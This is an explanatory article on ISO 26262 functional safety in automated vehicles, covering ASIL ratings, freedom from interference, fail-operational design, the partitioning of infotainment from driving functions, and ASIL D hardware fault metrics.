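# Separating safety-critical from non-safety-critical systems in automated vehicles under ISO 26262

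## Vehicle electronics and the basic terms of ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition in 2011 and the second in 2018. Carmakers and their suppliers use it to decide how rigorously they must design and check each system whose failure could injure someone.

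An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for some or all of a journey. Its safety-critical systems are those whose malfunction could cause a crash, such as perception, planning, steering and braking. The remaining systems are non-safety-critical, typically infotainment (music, maps, screens) and most of the equipment that exchanges data with the outside world. Partitioning separates the two groups so that a fault or intrusion in a non-safety-critical system does not disable or misdirect a safety-critical one.

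### One camera image and one song

The computers in a vehicle are called electronic control units (ECUs). Kabir, Boddupalli and colleagues (2024) write in *Automotive Functional Safety* that standard models have a few dozen ECUs and high-end ones over a hundred. They divide the electronics into five domains: powertrain, chassis (including braking and stability), body (doors, lights, climate), telematics (which in their scheme also includes entertainment and navigation) and passive safety (such as airbags).

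Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of an automated car. A forward camera captures the scene and sends the image over a cable to the driving computer. Perception software there, usually a neural network, marks the parts of the image that show people, vehicles and road. Another program combines the result with radar or lidar measurements to estimate the pedestrian's position and speed. Planning software then predicts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, compares possible paths for the car and selects one that requires hard braking. The driving computer sends a message with the required deceleration over an in-vehicle network to the brake ECU, which raises the braking force at the wheels. The whole sequence has to finish within a fraction of a second every time.

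A streamed song takes another route. The telematics unit, the onboard computer that connects the car to mobile networks and the manufacturer's servers, receives packets of compressed audio by radio and forwards them to the infotainment computer, where a decoder converts them to sound for the amplifier and speakers. If a packet arrives half a second late, stored audio covers the gap, or the passenger hears a pause. Kabir and colleagues describe the same contrast between domains, in which chassis electronics must meet hard deadlines while telematics needs high data throughput.

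The two tasks do not need to share hardware, but in a current car they may do so in several places. The brake request and the audio packets may cross the same network switch or gateway, an ECU that connects vehicle networks and controls which messages pass between them. Both computers may draw current from one battery through one voltage converter, take the time from one clock and release heat into one cooling circuit. In the most integrated designs, the driving software and the music player run on the same chip and use the same memory. The industry is moving towards more sharing. *Infineon on the shift from domain-based to zonal architecture* (Richardson, 2026) describes the move away from separate computers for each domain. A zonal design groups the wiring by location in the car and typically concentrates the computing in a few powerful machines.

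### What ISO 26262 covers

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It covers the hazards that arise when these systems malfunction, alone or in interaction with each other. It excludes fire, electric shock and toxic fumes unless such a malfunction directly causes them. It also excludes "nominal performance", which is how well a system works when nothing in it has broken.

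That exclusion matters a great deal for automated driving. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2025) divides the causes of unsafe behaviour among three standards. If a memory cell in the driving computer flips and sets the requested deceleration to zero as the car approaches the pedestrian, the car has malfunctioned and ISO 26262 applies. If every part works as designed but the neural network fails to recognise the pedestrian against a low sun, ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality, applies. If an attacker enters through the telematics unit and suppresses the brake message, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

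Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, regards security as largely independent of the other two fields and thinks engineers can work on it separately. Ward is less sure and lists dependencies and even conflicts between the standards among the open problems. Ward's doubt seems the better guide for partitioning, because the same gateway may have to stop both a defective infotainment computer that floods the network and an intruder who impersonates a legitimate sender. A filter that is sufficient against accidental faults may not stop a deliberate attack.

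The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 has twelve parts, most of which follow a development project from start to finish. Parts 1 and 2 cover vocabulary and management. In the concept phase (Part 3), engineers define a function, list the ways it could malfunction and set safety goals. They refine these goals into requirements for the system (Part 4), the hardware (Part 5) and the software (Part 6), then test each level against its requirements, from the lowest level up. Part 7 covers production, operation and scrapping, and Part 8 covers supporting processes such as the control of changes. Part 9 bears most directly on partitioning. It contains the rules for the coexistence of elements of different criticality, for splitting requirements between redundant elements, and for analysing dependent failures. Parts 10 and 11 offer guidance, with Part 11 covering semiconductors, and Part 12 adapts the standard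 to motorcycles.

When Schildbach wrote, neither the United States nor the European Union had made ISO 26262 law, but a manufacturer facing a liability claim could cite compliance as evidence of good practice. China has since gone further. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), a Chinese trade-press article, describes three mandatory national standards, on automatic emergency braking, combined driver assistance and automated driving. All three refer to GB/T 34590, the Chinese counterpart of ISO 26262, and require a review of functional-safety documents for approval, alongside track and road tests. Xi Wenxia, a chip-safety specialist quoted in the article, says the review is needed because road tests cannot reproduce the full range of faults inside a chip.

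As of early December 2026, the 2018 edition remains in force, but its revision is well advanced. The revision began on 21 October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. National standards bodies have been voting on drafts of the third edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026), since 14 October 2026, and the twelve-week ballot ends in early January 2027. *Safety and security of electrical and electronic components in road vehicles*, a committee page of the British standards body BSI, lists Part 9 among the drafts open for public comment, so its rules on coexistence could still change. Ward expected publication in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change.

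### Elements, faults and levels

A project under ISO 26262 starts with an item, which is a system or combination of systems that carries out a function of the whole vehicle, such as automatic emergency braking. Every part of the item is called an element, whether it is a complete subsystem, a chip or a single software routine.

A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, and a failure is the resulting loss of the element's intended behaviour. The safety consultancy exida gives the example of a program that calculates the vehicle's speed. The fault is an unhandled overflow, a number too large for the space reserved for it, and the failure is the wrong speed the program then outputs. Neither term implies danger, since a seat heater that stays cold has failed in the same sense as a brake ECU that does not apply the brakes.

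Ward divides faults by origin into random hardware faults and systematic faults. A random hardware fault is a chance breakdown, such as a solder joint cracking in one car out of thousands. A systematic fault is a mistake in the design or code, so every copy of the product contains it.

The Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) expresses how much rigour a safety requirement demands, from A (least) to D (most). Engineers derive it from how severe the possible injury is, how often the situation occurs and how likely the driver is to prevent harm. If the result falls below A, they label the function QM, for quality management, which according to ISO's vocabulary "is not an ASIL". Ordinary good engineering is then enough, and ISO 26262 sets no safety requirement.

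An ASIL applies to a requirement, and only by extension to a piece of equipment. One brake ECU may have to meet an ASIL D requirement never to lose braking force without warning and also keep a QM log of pad wear for the workshop. Ward complains that people use the term too readily and without its context. A supplier that advertises an "ASIL D chip" is claiming that the chip can meet requirements of that level under certain assumptions about the rest of the system. Those assumptions cause disputes. The functional-safety team of the Chinese chipmaker Novosense, quoted in 董's article, says the most common disputes are over mismatched levels, where a supplier declares a chip suitable up to ASIL C and the customer builds it into an ASIL D controller. The team does not rule this out, but says that the customer must then supply the missing safety mechanisms and the evidence for them.

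### How one failure leads to another

Partitioning deals with failures that spread from one element to others. ISO 26262 distinguishes two ways the failures of several elements can be connected.

A cascading failure occurs when the failure of one element causes another to fail. For example, if a car's music decoder and braking software share memory, a corrupt audio file can make the decoder write past the end of its own region and overwrite the deceleration value that the braking software is about to send. The braking software then sends an incorrect brake request.

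In a common-cause failure, two or more elements fail because of a single event or root cause, without one failure causing another. If the main driving computer and its backup both draw power from the same cable, a break in that cable stops both at once. ISO also describes common-cause failures in which the elements fail in the same manner, which can be harder to detect. For example, a system may compare two temperature sensors and raise an alarm when their readings differ by 5 °C or more. If one cause shifts both readings by a similar amount, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system raises no alarm.

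These definitions lead to two properties that engineers want in a design. One is freedom from interference, the absence of cascading failures between elements that could violate a safety requirement. In the car with the shared memory, a memory protection unit, a circuit that prevents each program from writing outside its own region, can help provide it. When the decoder attempts its stray write, the circuit blocks it and the operating system shuts the decoder down, so the music stops but braking continues. The album cover may also vanish from the screen, which is a cascading failure but violates no safety requirement. As exida points out, elements can have such harmless cascades between them and still be free from interference.

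Independence is stricter than freedom from interference, because it requires the absence of both cascading and common-cause failures that could violate a safety requirement. A main brake controller and a backup in separate housings, wired so that neither can disturb the other, are free from interference. If they share one battery, they are not independent, because a dead battery ends all electronic braking. Separate supplies remove that cause, but the designers must still look for others, such as an identical software defect in both controllers.

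A music player needs only freedom from interference, meaning that its failures must not cause safety-critical systems to fail. A backup brake needs independence from the main brake, which also rules out both failing from a shared cause. If a power loss stops both the music player and the braking computer, the danger comes from losing the braking computer. The danger would be the same in a car with no music player, and moving the player elsewhere would not remove it. A backup brake, however, is useless if it fails together with the main one. A power supply shared by the music player and the driving computer still needs attention, because a short circuit in the audio amplifier could pull down the computer's voltage and make it fail too, which is a cascading failure.

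Working from the 2011 edition, exida notes that Part 9 uses "interference" only for failures that cascade from an element with a lower ASIL, or none, to one with a higher ASIL. "Freedom from interference" covers cascading failures in any direction, so two ASIL B programs that can corrupt each other's memory lack it, even though neither "interferes" with the other in the narrower sense.

### Shared hardware under the standard

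ISO 26262 does not require a carmaker to build two physically separate subsystems. Ward describes the standard as a framework that specifies "what" engineers must do but not necessarily "how". It grades requirements, and it requires freedom from interference and independence where the safety argument relies on them. Part 9 has a clause on criteria for the coexistence of elements, which would have little purpose if every level needed separate hardware.

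According to Schildbach, ISO 26262 requires developers to build all software components on one ECU to the highest ASIL among them, unless the components sit in partitions with demonstrable freedom from interference. A carmaker who wants both a music player and ASIL D braking software therefore has three options. It can develop the player to ASIL D, which would be very expensive for a program that changes every few months. It can give the player its own computer. Or it can run both on one computer and prove that the partition prevents interference. This last arrangement is called mixed criticality, which means that software of different ASILs, or of an ASIL and QM, runs on the same hardware.

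Proving that systems don't interfere with each other gets harder as more functions move onto fewer computers. Schildbach lists centralised computers among the main difficulties in applying ISO 26262 to automated vehicles. Ward raises the more basic problem of defining an item. The standard's drafters had self-contained systems in mind, such as braking or steering, each of which made a natural item. When one computer contributes to nearly every function of the car, engineers have to decide afresh where an item ends before they can show that nothing outside it interferes with it.

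### When switching off is not safe

For most of the history of car electronics, a system that detected its own fault could shut down. In stability control, for example, an ECU that detects an implausible sensor reading turns the function off and lights a warning lamp, and the driver carries on with ordinary steering and brakes. Engineers call such a system fail-silent because after a fault it produces no output instead of a wrong one. Schildbach argues that ISO 26262 was developed around such systems and rests on the tacit assumption that a vehicle reaches a safe state once the faulty function is off.

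Without a driver, the assumption often fails. A car at 110 kilometres per hour covers about 30 metres every second. If its driving computer stops sending commands in a bend, nobody takes the wheel, and the car leaves its lane within a second or two. Steering and braking must therefore be fail-operational, meaning that they keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance, at least until the vehicle has completed a safe stop. A safe stop is a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to rest at acceptable risk. The absence of a driver also raises the ASILs, because no one is there to prevent the harm.

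Automated vehicles have to remain fail-operational on public roads at ordinary speeds. Schildbach writes that they have to remain so at all times, which is a little too strong, since a parked car can switch off and a slow shuttle on a closed site may need only brakes that apply themselves when the power fails. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 partly addressed this need by adding guidance on fault tolerance. Its vocabulary also defines availability as the capability of a product to provide a stated function on demand, which makes the loss of a function itself something to guard against.

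Fail-silence is still useful in a driverless car at the level of individual computers. A computer that detects its own fault should stop sending output, so that it does not issue wrong commands while the backup takes over. This lets the vehicle keep operating, provided that the fault has not also affected the backup.

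## Which functions belong on which side

Engineers use a hazard analysis and risk assessment to find out which functions could cause a crash if they malfunction. They usually do this before settling the hardware details, and they assign an ASIL or QM to each way a function could go wrong.

### How engineers rate a hazard

The procedure, as Schildbach describes it, starts with a list of the item's possible malfunctions, which engineers compile from brainstorming, systematic methods and records of earlier failures. They combine each malfunction with the situations the vehicle may be in. Steering that moves by itself does no harm in a parked car and may kill on a motorway, so the engineers rate the combination of malfunction and situation, known as a hazardous event. Each event gets three ratings:

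- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (almost never) to E4 (very frequently). It measures how often the vehicle is in the situation, such as motorway driving, and has nothing to do with how often the steering fails.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

If any rating is zero, the event is QM. Otherwise engineers can add the three ratings. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. The standard itself uses a table. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) reproduces it, and the sums match all 36 cells. Only the cell for S3, E4 and C3 contains ASIL D.

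For each event with an ASIL, the engineers write a safety goal, which is a top-level requirement to prevent the event or limit the harm. The detailed requirements derived from the goal inherit its ASIL. A requirement that serves several goals takes the highest ASIL among them.

If a fault steers an automated car towards the next lane at 120 kilometres per hour on a motorway, with nobody at the wheel, people may die, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because many cars spend a large part of their operating time on motorways, and controllability is C3 because nobody can take the wheel. These ratings add up to 10, so the goal of preventing unintended steering gets ASIL D. The steering ECU inherits that level, and so does the part of the driving computer that issues steering commands, unless the engineers can split the requirement between redundant elements.

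If the music player freezes on the same motorway, the situation is just as frequent, but the failure injures nobody. Severity is therefore S0, and the event is QM whatever its exposure and controllability ratings. A sudden burst of noise at full volume is slightly harder to rate because it could startle a driver. Engineers would probably still rate it C0, since drivers generally keep control of the car and a driverless car has no driver to startle.

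The music player's QM rating covers only playing music. The partition still has to keep the player's software from interfering with the steering software.

The ratings leave room for judgement. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) analyses a fully automated car under development at the German company Continental. It rates the loss of steering on a highway S3, E3 and C3, which makes it ASIL C. The motorway case above differs only in its exposure rating of E4, which raises it to ASIL D, the standard's most demanding level. E4 seems the more natural choice for a car meant to use motorways regularly.

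The initial list of hazards depends just as much on judgement. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues used a method that also looks for dangerous interactions between parts that all work correctly, and found 176 hazards. If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody rates it, and the function behind it may be wrongly classed as non-safety-critical.

### What changes without a driver

In an ordinary car, many ASILs are low because the driver can intervene. The table below, derived from the one in Mohan's thesis, gives the ASIL for an event that is easy to control (C1) and for the same event when nobody can control it (C3).

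| | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | QM → QM | QM → QM | QM → A | QM → B |
| S2 | QM → QM | QM → A | QM → B | A → C |
| S3 | QM → A | QM → B | A → C | B → D |

At C1, nine of the twelve combinations of severity and exposure are QM and none exceeds ASIL B. At C3, only three are QM. Removing the driver therefore tightens the requirements on steering and brakes, and it can also move functions that previously needed no safety requirements onto the safety-critical side.

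The controllability rating depends on the level of automation, which the engineering association SAE International defines on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself under specific conditions, but a person must take over on request. At Level 4, it also handles its own failures within a limited set of conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. Schildbach expects the rating to generally rise to C3 from Level 3 upwards. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues assigned C3 to every hazardous event of their Level 5 car.

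Rating every hazard C3 goes too far, though, because people outside the vehicle can sometimes avoid the harm. Mohan describes controllability as the ability of the driver "or others at risk" to act. In *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017) assessed a vehicle that follows a road-maintenance crew along the hard shoulder of German motorways, with nobody on board and at no more than 12 kilometres per hour. They rated detecting obstacles in its path QM, because people can generally get out of the way of something so slow. The same function would get a high ASIL in a driverless car at ordinary speed.

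The team also found that a design decision can move an ASIL from one function to another. At first, the goal of staying within the hard-shoulder markings was rated ASIL D, which placed high demands on the sensors, control logic and steering. The team then added a separate goal of limiting the steering angle. With a small angle, a faulty vehicle drifts into the traffic lane slowly enough for other drivers to react. The new goal was rated ASIL D, and the goal of staying within the markings dropped to ASIL B. The change is worthwhile because a steering limit is far easier to verify than software that recognises road markings.

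This analysis is valuable because such analyses are rarely public, but Stolte and colleagues acknowledge that the severity and controllability ratings are based purely on expert opinion. They needed several rounds to reach a consistent result, even for a vehicle with such a narrow task.

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the driver's contribution to controllability with two ratings. The first rates how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a fallback system in time, from T0 (best) to T3. The second rates how well other road users can anticipate the vehicle's movements, from P0 to P3. The combined rating is the T number, plus 1 for P2 or 2 for P3, capped at 3. A vehicle with a reliable but degraded fallback (T1) and somewhat unpredictable behaviour (P2) would score 2, whereas the blanket rule gives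 C3.

They offer this score as supplementary evidence, not as a replacement for the official rating. They also warn against counting a fallback twice. If engineers cite a backup computer as the reason for a lower ASIL, they generally cannot cite it again as the safety measure that satisfies the requirement. In another of their examples, a car may be designed to fall back seamlessly, but if the shoulder is blocked, it may only be able to stop in its lane. A rating based on the design alone would then be too optimistic. The thresholds still need calibration, so for now C3 remains the prudent starting point for a driverless car at speed.

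A driver can also detect hazards such as fire. Mohan gives the example of a short circuit in the infotainment system. Software may detect the short circuit at once, but detecting a fire takes a well-placed sensor. In an ordinary car, the driver would smell smoke and pull over. Engineers who reuse an infotainment unit in a driverless vehicle therefore have to repeat the hazard analysis, even though playing music is still QM.

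### Le Lann's strict partition

Le Lann (2018), in *Autonomic Vehicular Networks*, proposes a much stricter separation than ISO 26262 requires. Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, argues that vehicles should follow the practice of aerospace and of chemical and nuclear plants, which keep critical and non-critical functions strictly apart. The onboard system has three parts, two of them safety-critical:

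- The robotics part takes in data from radars, lidars and cameras, runs the AI and has exclusive control of the vehicle's motion.
- The coordination part exchanges messages with vehicles close enough to collide with, over radio links of about 30 to 60 metres and over optical links. Its algorithms must reach agreement within a guaranteed time, for instance on who goes first at a junction without traffic lights.
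- The non-safety-critical part holds the longer-range links to other vehicles and roadside equipment, the mobile connection, internet access, cloud services and infotainment.

The two safety-critical parts have their own processors and real-time operating systems and must comply with ASIL D. They share a clock and a tamper-proof device that records significant events and can trigger a stop. The central rule is that the non-safety-critical part cannot write to the safety-critical subsystem's data space.

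If the car ahead brakes hard, data about it reaches the robotics part through two permitted flows. The robotics part receives radar and camera data directly. The car ahead also reports its braking over the short-range link, and the coordination part writes the content of that message into memory it shares with the robotics part. The robotics part combines this with its own measurements and commands the brakes. None of this passes through the non-safety-critical part.

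A message from further away, such as a notice of a closed lane, arrives in the non-safety-critical part and normally stays there. The coordination part may import it if it is authentic, meaning that its claimed sender really sent it. *Cyberphysical Constructs and Concepts for Fully Automated Networked Vehicles* (Le Lann, 2019) describes the procedure. The non-safety-critical part places the message in a designated area of memory that it shares with the coordination part, and posts a notification. The coordination part, which is on the safety-critical side, then initiates the transfer into protected memory and processes the message's contents, which must not include executable code.

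The vehicle also sends information out through the long-range radios on the non-safety-critical side. After a forced stop, it broadcasts its location and some recorded data to bodies such as the police or the insurer. Vehicles travelling in a group can report the group's length and position for traffic statistics.

The 2019 report is also more explicit about hardware. The two sides must run on different processors with different storage and operating systems, "physically separated, in isolation from each other". Safety-critical functions may not rely on roadside units, cloud services or control centres, with the sole exception of satellite positioning and time. Le Lann doubts that cars need built-in infotainment, since passengers carry smartphones and the car could provide power and a screen.

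In this design, most failures on the non-safety-critical side cannot affect the brakes. A crashed music player or a flood of internet traffic cannot take processing time from the driving software, because the two sides share no processor. Le Lann goes further and concludes that remote attacks cannot compromise safety and can at worst disrupt convenience services.

That conclusion is too strong, because the imported messages are a route in. Authentication establishes who sent a message, but a legitimate sender can be wrong or have been hacked. A malformed message can also trigger a defect in the program that reads it, even if the message contains no executable code. The 2018 paper does not specify which part checks authenticity. If the non-safety-critical part did so, an intruder there could approve forged messages. Le Lann also allows for the possibility of malware in the coordination part,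 and relies on quick detection and a forced stop to remove the affected vehicle from traffic.

The 2018 paper argues from design principles and reports no test of the partition. The 2019 report contains mathematical arguments about safe distances and coordination between vehicles, but leaves detailed treatment of cybersecurity to later publications. Le Lann therefore argues for the partition by analogy with industries where separation is established practice. This is reasonable, but those industries accept costs and weights that a carmaker would not.

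### From separate ECUs to a single chip

Carmakers are moving in the opposite direction. Production vehicles use four broad layouts, which often overlap. A zonal layout concerns the wiring and a central computer concerns the software, so one vehicle can have both.

| Layout | Where the driving software and the music player run | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed | On separate ECUs, one for each function or small group of functions | Networks, gateway, power supply |
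| Domain | On separate, larger computers for driving and for infotainment | Networks, gateway, power supply |
| Zonal | On a few powerful computers, with smaller controllers that connect nearby devices | Zone controllers, cables, power distribution |
| Central | On one computer, or even one chip | Memory, clock, power supply, cooling |

The older layouts separate functions less than their number of ECUs suggests. Mohan reports that one truck Scania built in 2013 had about 1,400 functional elements with some 15,000 communication links between them. An ECU in its own housing can still wait for a message that never arrives, or act on a wrong one. However, programs on other ECUs cannot access its memory, which is an advantage over a shared chip.

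Suppliers now offer chips that combine many vehicle domains rather than putting them on separate chips. *NXP puts AI at the vehicle core* (Peddie, 2026) describes NXP's S32N7, which hosts eight domains on one chip with 20 processor cores. Bosch is already running sample ECUs with it, and production vehicles are due from 2027.

Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride Flex combines driver assistance with cockpit displays and infotainment. In January 2026, Qualcomm (2026) called it the first such mixed-criticality platform on the market. Moyer's *Qualcomm Integrates Cockpit, ADAS* notes that the platform's workloads range from software with no safety role to software that needs ASIL D. According to Mobility Engineering's *Snapdragon Ride Flex Puts Safety, Infotainment onto Single Chip*, the chip has a separate ASIL D section and runs the other software in isolated virtual machines.

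Computer Weekly's *CES 2026 rubber hits the road for Qualcomm automotive* reports that the supplier ZF sells one computer that can act as a domain, zone or central controller. ZF and Qualcomm also want to develop a joint system for driver assistance and infotainment.

The case for consolidation is mainly economic. Qualcomm (2026) promises carmakers less complexity, lower costs and a faster route to market, and WardsAuto reports that a low-cost system with both functions on one chip is helping Qualcomm gain customers. Replacing two computers with one eliminates a housing, a power supply and a cooling circuit. In a zonal layout, a door's switches, lamps and sensors connect to a nearby controller instead of each having a long cable to its own ECU, which reduces copper, weight and assembly work. A carmaker can also update a few large computers more easily than a hundred small ones from dozens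 of suppliers.

These advantages are plausible, but the chipmaker gives no figures to support them. The carmaker also has to spend some of the saving on proving that the partition works. Without that proof, it would have to develop even the music player to ASIL D, which would cost far more than a second chip. The proof also has to remain valid after every update. A new version of the music player may use more memory bandwidth and slow down the driving software without accessing any of its data.

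The strongest objection to running safety-critical and other software on the same chip is that the chip itself can fail. If one chip runs both the music player and the driver-assistance software, its failure disables both, but the driver can still steer and brake. In a driverless car, the same failure leaves nobody in control unless a second computer can bring the car to a safe stop. The success of shared chips in driver assistance is therefore weak evidence for using them in driverless cars.

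In a driverless car, the driving software can share a chip with the music player if its backup runs on another chip. Mobility Engineering reports that Qualcomm planned to use two Flex chips and two AI accelerators for the highest automation levels, but it presents them as a way to add computing power. A second chip adds safety only if it can stop the car after the first one fails.

### Functions that fit neither side

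Some functions look like infotainment or telematics but affect how the vehicle moves. It is usually better to divide such a function into requirements and rate each one, because putting the whole function on one side rarely works.

**Rear-view image.** In a car with a driver, the most dangerous malfunction is a frozen picture. Drivers who see a blank screen know to look round, but a frozen image may show an empty driveway after a child has walked into it. Suppose engineers rate this S3 and E3. If they expect most drivers to check their mirrors as well (C1), the result is ASIL A, and if they are less confident (C2), it is ASIL B. The display therefore needs a mechanism that detects a frozen image and blanks the screen, even if it is otherwise used for infotainment.

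In a driverless car, nobody relies on the camera image shown on the screen, so displaying it to passengers can be rated QM. But the camera may now supply the perception software and inherit a high ASIL from it. A sensible design sends the image to the driving computer first and passes a copy to the screen, so that a defective screen cannot delay or block the camera.

**Takeover warnings.** At Level 3, the warning that asks a person to take over is safety-critical, because someone who misses it may let the car carry on into a situation it cannot handle. This is true even if the warning comes from the same screen and loudspeakers as the music. Stolte and colleagues also treated the operating-mode display in their maintenance vehicle as safety-critical. They gave it ASIL A because a wrong display could contribute to the vehicle entering the traffic lane. The experts had underestimated the effort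 this part of the system would take.

A music player can drown out a warning even when it is working correctly, so the car needs either a separate buzzer or a way for the driving software to mute the music without relying on the infotainment computer. A missed warning is less dangerous if the car can stop safely by itself when nobody responds. At Level 4 the car does not depend on a person taking over, so a missed message to the passengers is usually only an inconvenience.

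**Map updates.** The download can be QM, since a late map does no harm if the car has a valid older one, but using the map is safety-critical. In Le Lann's design, the vehicle uses its stored map to determine the road type and the highest permitted speed, so a corrupted map could make it drive too fast. The telematics unit can fetch the file, but the safety-critical side should check that it is complete and authentic before using it, and should compare the map with what the sensors detect. The comparison with the sensors is essential because an authentic but outdated map would pass the first check.

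Updates to the driving software are harder to fit into a strict partition. Le Lann bans executable code in imported messages, so updates could not be delivered over the mobile network, which removes one of the main attractions of central computers. A carmaker could install them at a workshop, much as Le Lann suggests renewing a vehicle's security credentials at secured places. Most carmakers would find that too slow and expensive, so they need a carefully guarded exception to the ban.

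In remote assistance, a person in a control centre helps a vehicle that cannot decide what to do, for example when a lorry blocks its lane. Le Lann counts this among the connected services and forbids safety-critical functions to depend on it. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues assumed such a dependence. Their list of possible accidents includes a collision after the car loses its link to the manufacturer's servers, and they derived the requirement that correct data must arrive from those servers without delay while the car is driving.

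No carmaker can guarantee that over a public mobile network, so Le Lann's rule is the better one to follow. The division depends on what the remote person is allowed to do. If the person only suggests a path, and the onboard software checks it for obstacles and can refuse it, the car just waits when the link is lost, although an outage across a whole fleet could still block streets. In this case the link can be QM, while the onboard check carries the ASIL. If the person steers and brakes directly, a delay of one second may cause a crash. The link is then part of the driving function, and the vehicle must be able to stop safely on its own when the connection fails.

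## What ASIL D requires of hardware and software

Safety goals concern the whole vehicle, so engineers break each one down into requirements they can check on a circuit board or in a program. In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (2018), written for the US road-safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Yount and colleagues did this for a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. One of their five safety goals is to prevent steering corrections so large that the car leaves the lane. They rated this goal ASIL D at every level of automation, even with an attentive driver. They assumed no limit on the torque the system can apply, and a driver would have little chance of countering a violent swerve.

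The computer that calculates the correction may violate the goal because its electronics fail or because its program calculates the wrong torque. Becker and colleagues derived requirements to address both causes. The computer must detect its own electronic failures and check every torque it calculates. If a torque exceeds the limit, the computer must switch to a safe state and warn the driver. The hardware must meet numerical targets for random faults, and the software must be tested as rigorously as its role demands. Becker and colleagues did not specify how quickly the computer must calculate a correction or how quickly the steering must apply it, because both times depend on the car.

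### The time between a fault and a hazard

A fault rarely causes a crash at once. If the torque calculation goes wrong on a straight road, the car still needs a moment to reach the edge of its lane. The time from the fault to the hazardous event is the fault-tolerant time interval. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the condition that every safety mechanism has to meet:

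detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time

Detection includes confirming that the fault is real, and the reaction ends when the system has reached a safe state.

*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter et al., 2021) describes a BMW system, already in road tests, with a main channel and a fallback channel that can each steer and brake the car. When a channel fails, software spread over several ECUs must activate a working fallback within 200 milliseconds, an ASIL D requirement. A car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 6 metres in that time.

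Suppose the main computer sends the fallback a message every 20 milliseconds, and three missing messages in a row count as a failure. Detection then takes about 60 milliseconds. If the fallback needs 40 milliseconds to take over and the steering motor needs another 50 to respond, the total is 150 milliseconds, which is within the limit. Waiting for six missing messages would prevent more false alarms but raise the total to 210 milliseconds, which is too slow.

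A human driver cannot meet a 200-millisecond limit. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which disengaged drivers took about 700 milliseconds to steer after a warning, and others in which drivers needed around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. In a driverless car, the limit covers only the switch to the fallback, and the safe stop that follows takes much longer.

The layout of the electronics affects the timing too. If a function is spread over many ECUs, each one uses part of the available time. *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* argues that a central computer can shorten the total time, but only if designers can keep it from becoming a single point of failure.

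### Three measures for random hardware faults

Engineers estimate how often each component will fail, using handbooks or test data. They express the rate in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. They then sort the faults by their effect on the safety goal:

- A single-point fault violates the goal by itself and occurs in a part that no safety mechanism protects.
- A residual fault also violates the goal by itself. It occurs in a protected part, but the mechanism misses it.
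- A latent fault does no harm by itself and goes unnoticed, but it allows a second fault to violate the goal. An example is a relay that should cut the power to a runaway steering motor but has stuck closed.

The remaining faults are either harmless or noticed before they can combine with another fault.

Let T be the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, U the rate of uncovered faults (single-point and residual together), L the rate of latent faults, and P the rate at which combinations of faults violate the goal. The three measures are:

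- single-point fault metric = 1 − U / T
- latent-fault metric = 1 − L / (T − U)
- rate of random failures that violate the goal = U + P

Verification Academy's *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes the single-point fault metric as the percentage of possible single defects that a circuit can tolerate, weighted by their likelihood. The metric counts latent faults as tolerated, and *ISO 26262 Fault Metrics Intro* suggests this is probably why the standard has a separate metric for them. The hourly rate, called the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is an average over the item's operational lifetime.

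| Measure | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| Random failures that violate the goal | below 100 FIT | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT equals 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The ASIL B values are only recommendations, and ASIL A has no targets. Becker and colleagues require developers to show that the hardware meets the two percentage targets for each safety goal separately. These numbers come from the current edition. The draft third edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 5*, still covers both the percentage metrics and the evaluation of random failures, but the targets could change before publication.

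Suppose a steering controller's safety-related hardware has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, or one expected fault per million hours. If the controller just reaches 99% on the single-point fault metric, 10 FIT remain uncovered. ASIL D requires the rate of random hardware failures that violate a safety goal to be below 10 FIT, so the uncovered faults alone reach that limit.

Up to 99 of the other 990 FIT may be latent. In the worst case, each latent fault disables the protection against all the remaining 891 FIT. Over a working life of 9,500 hours, combinations of a latent fault and a second fault would add at most about 0.8 FIT. The controller therefore passes both percentage tests but fails the hourly one. It would need a single-point fault metric of about 99.1% to pass all three.

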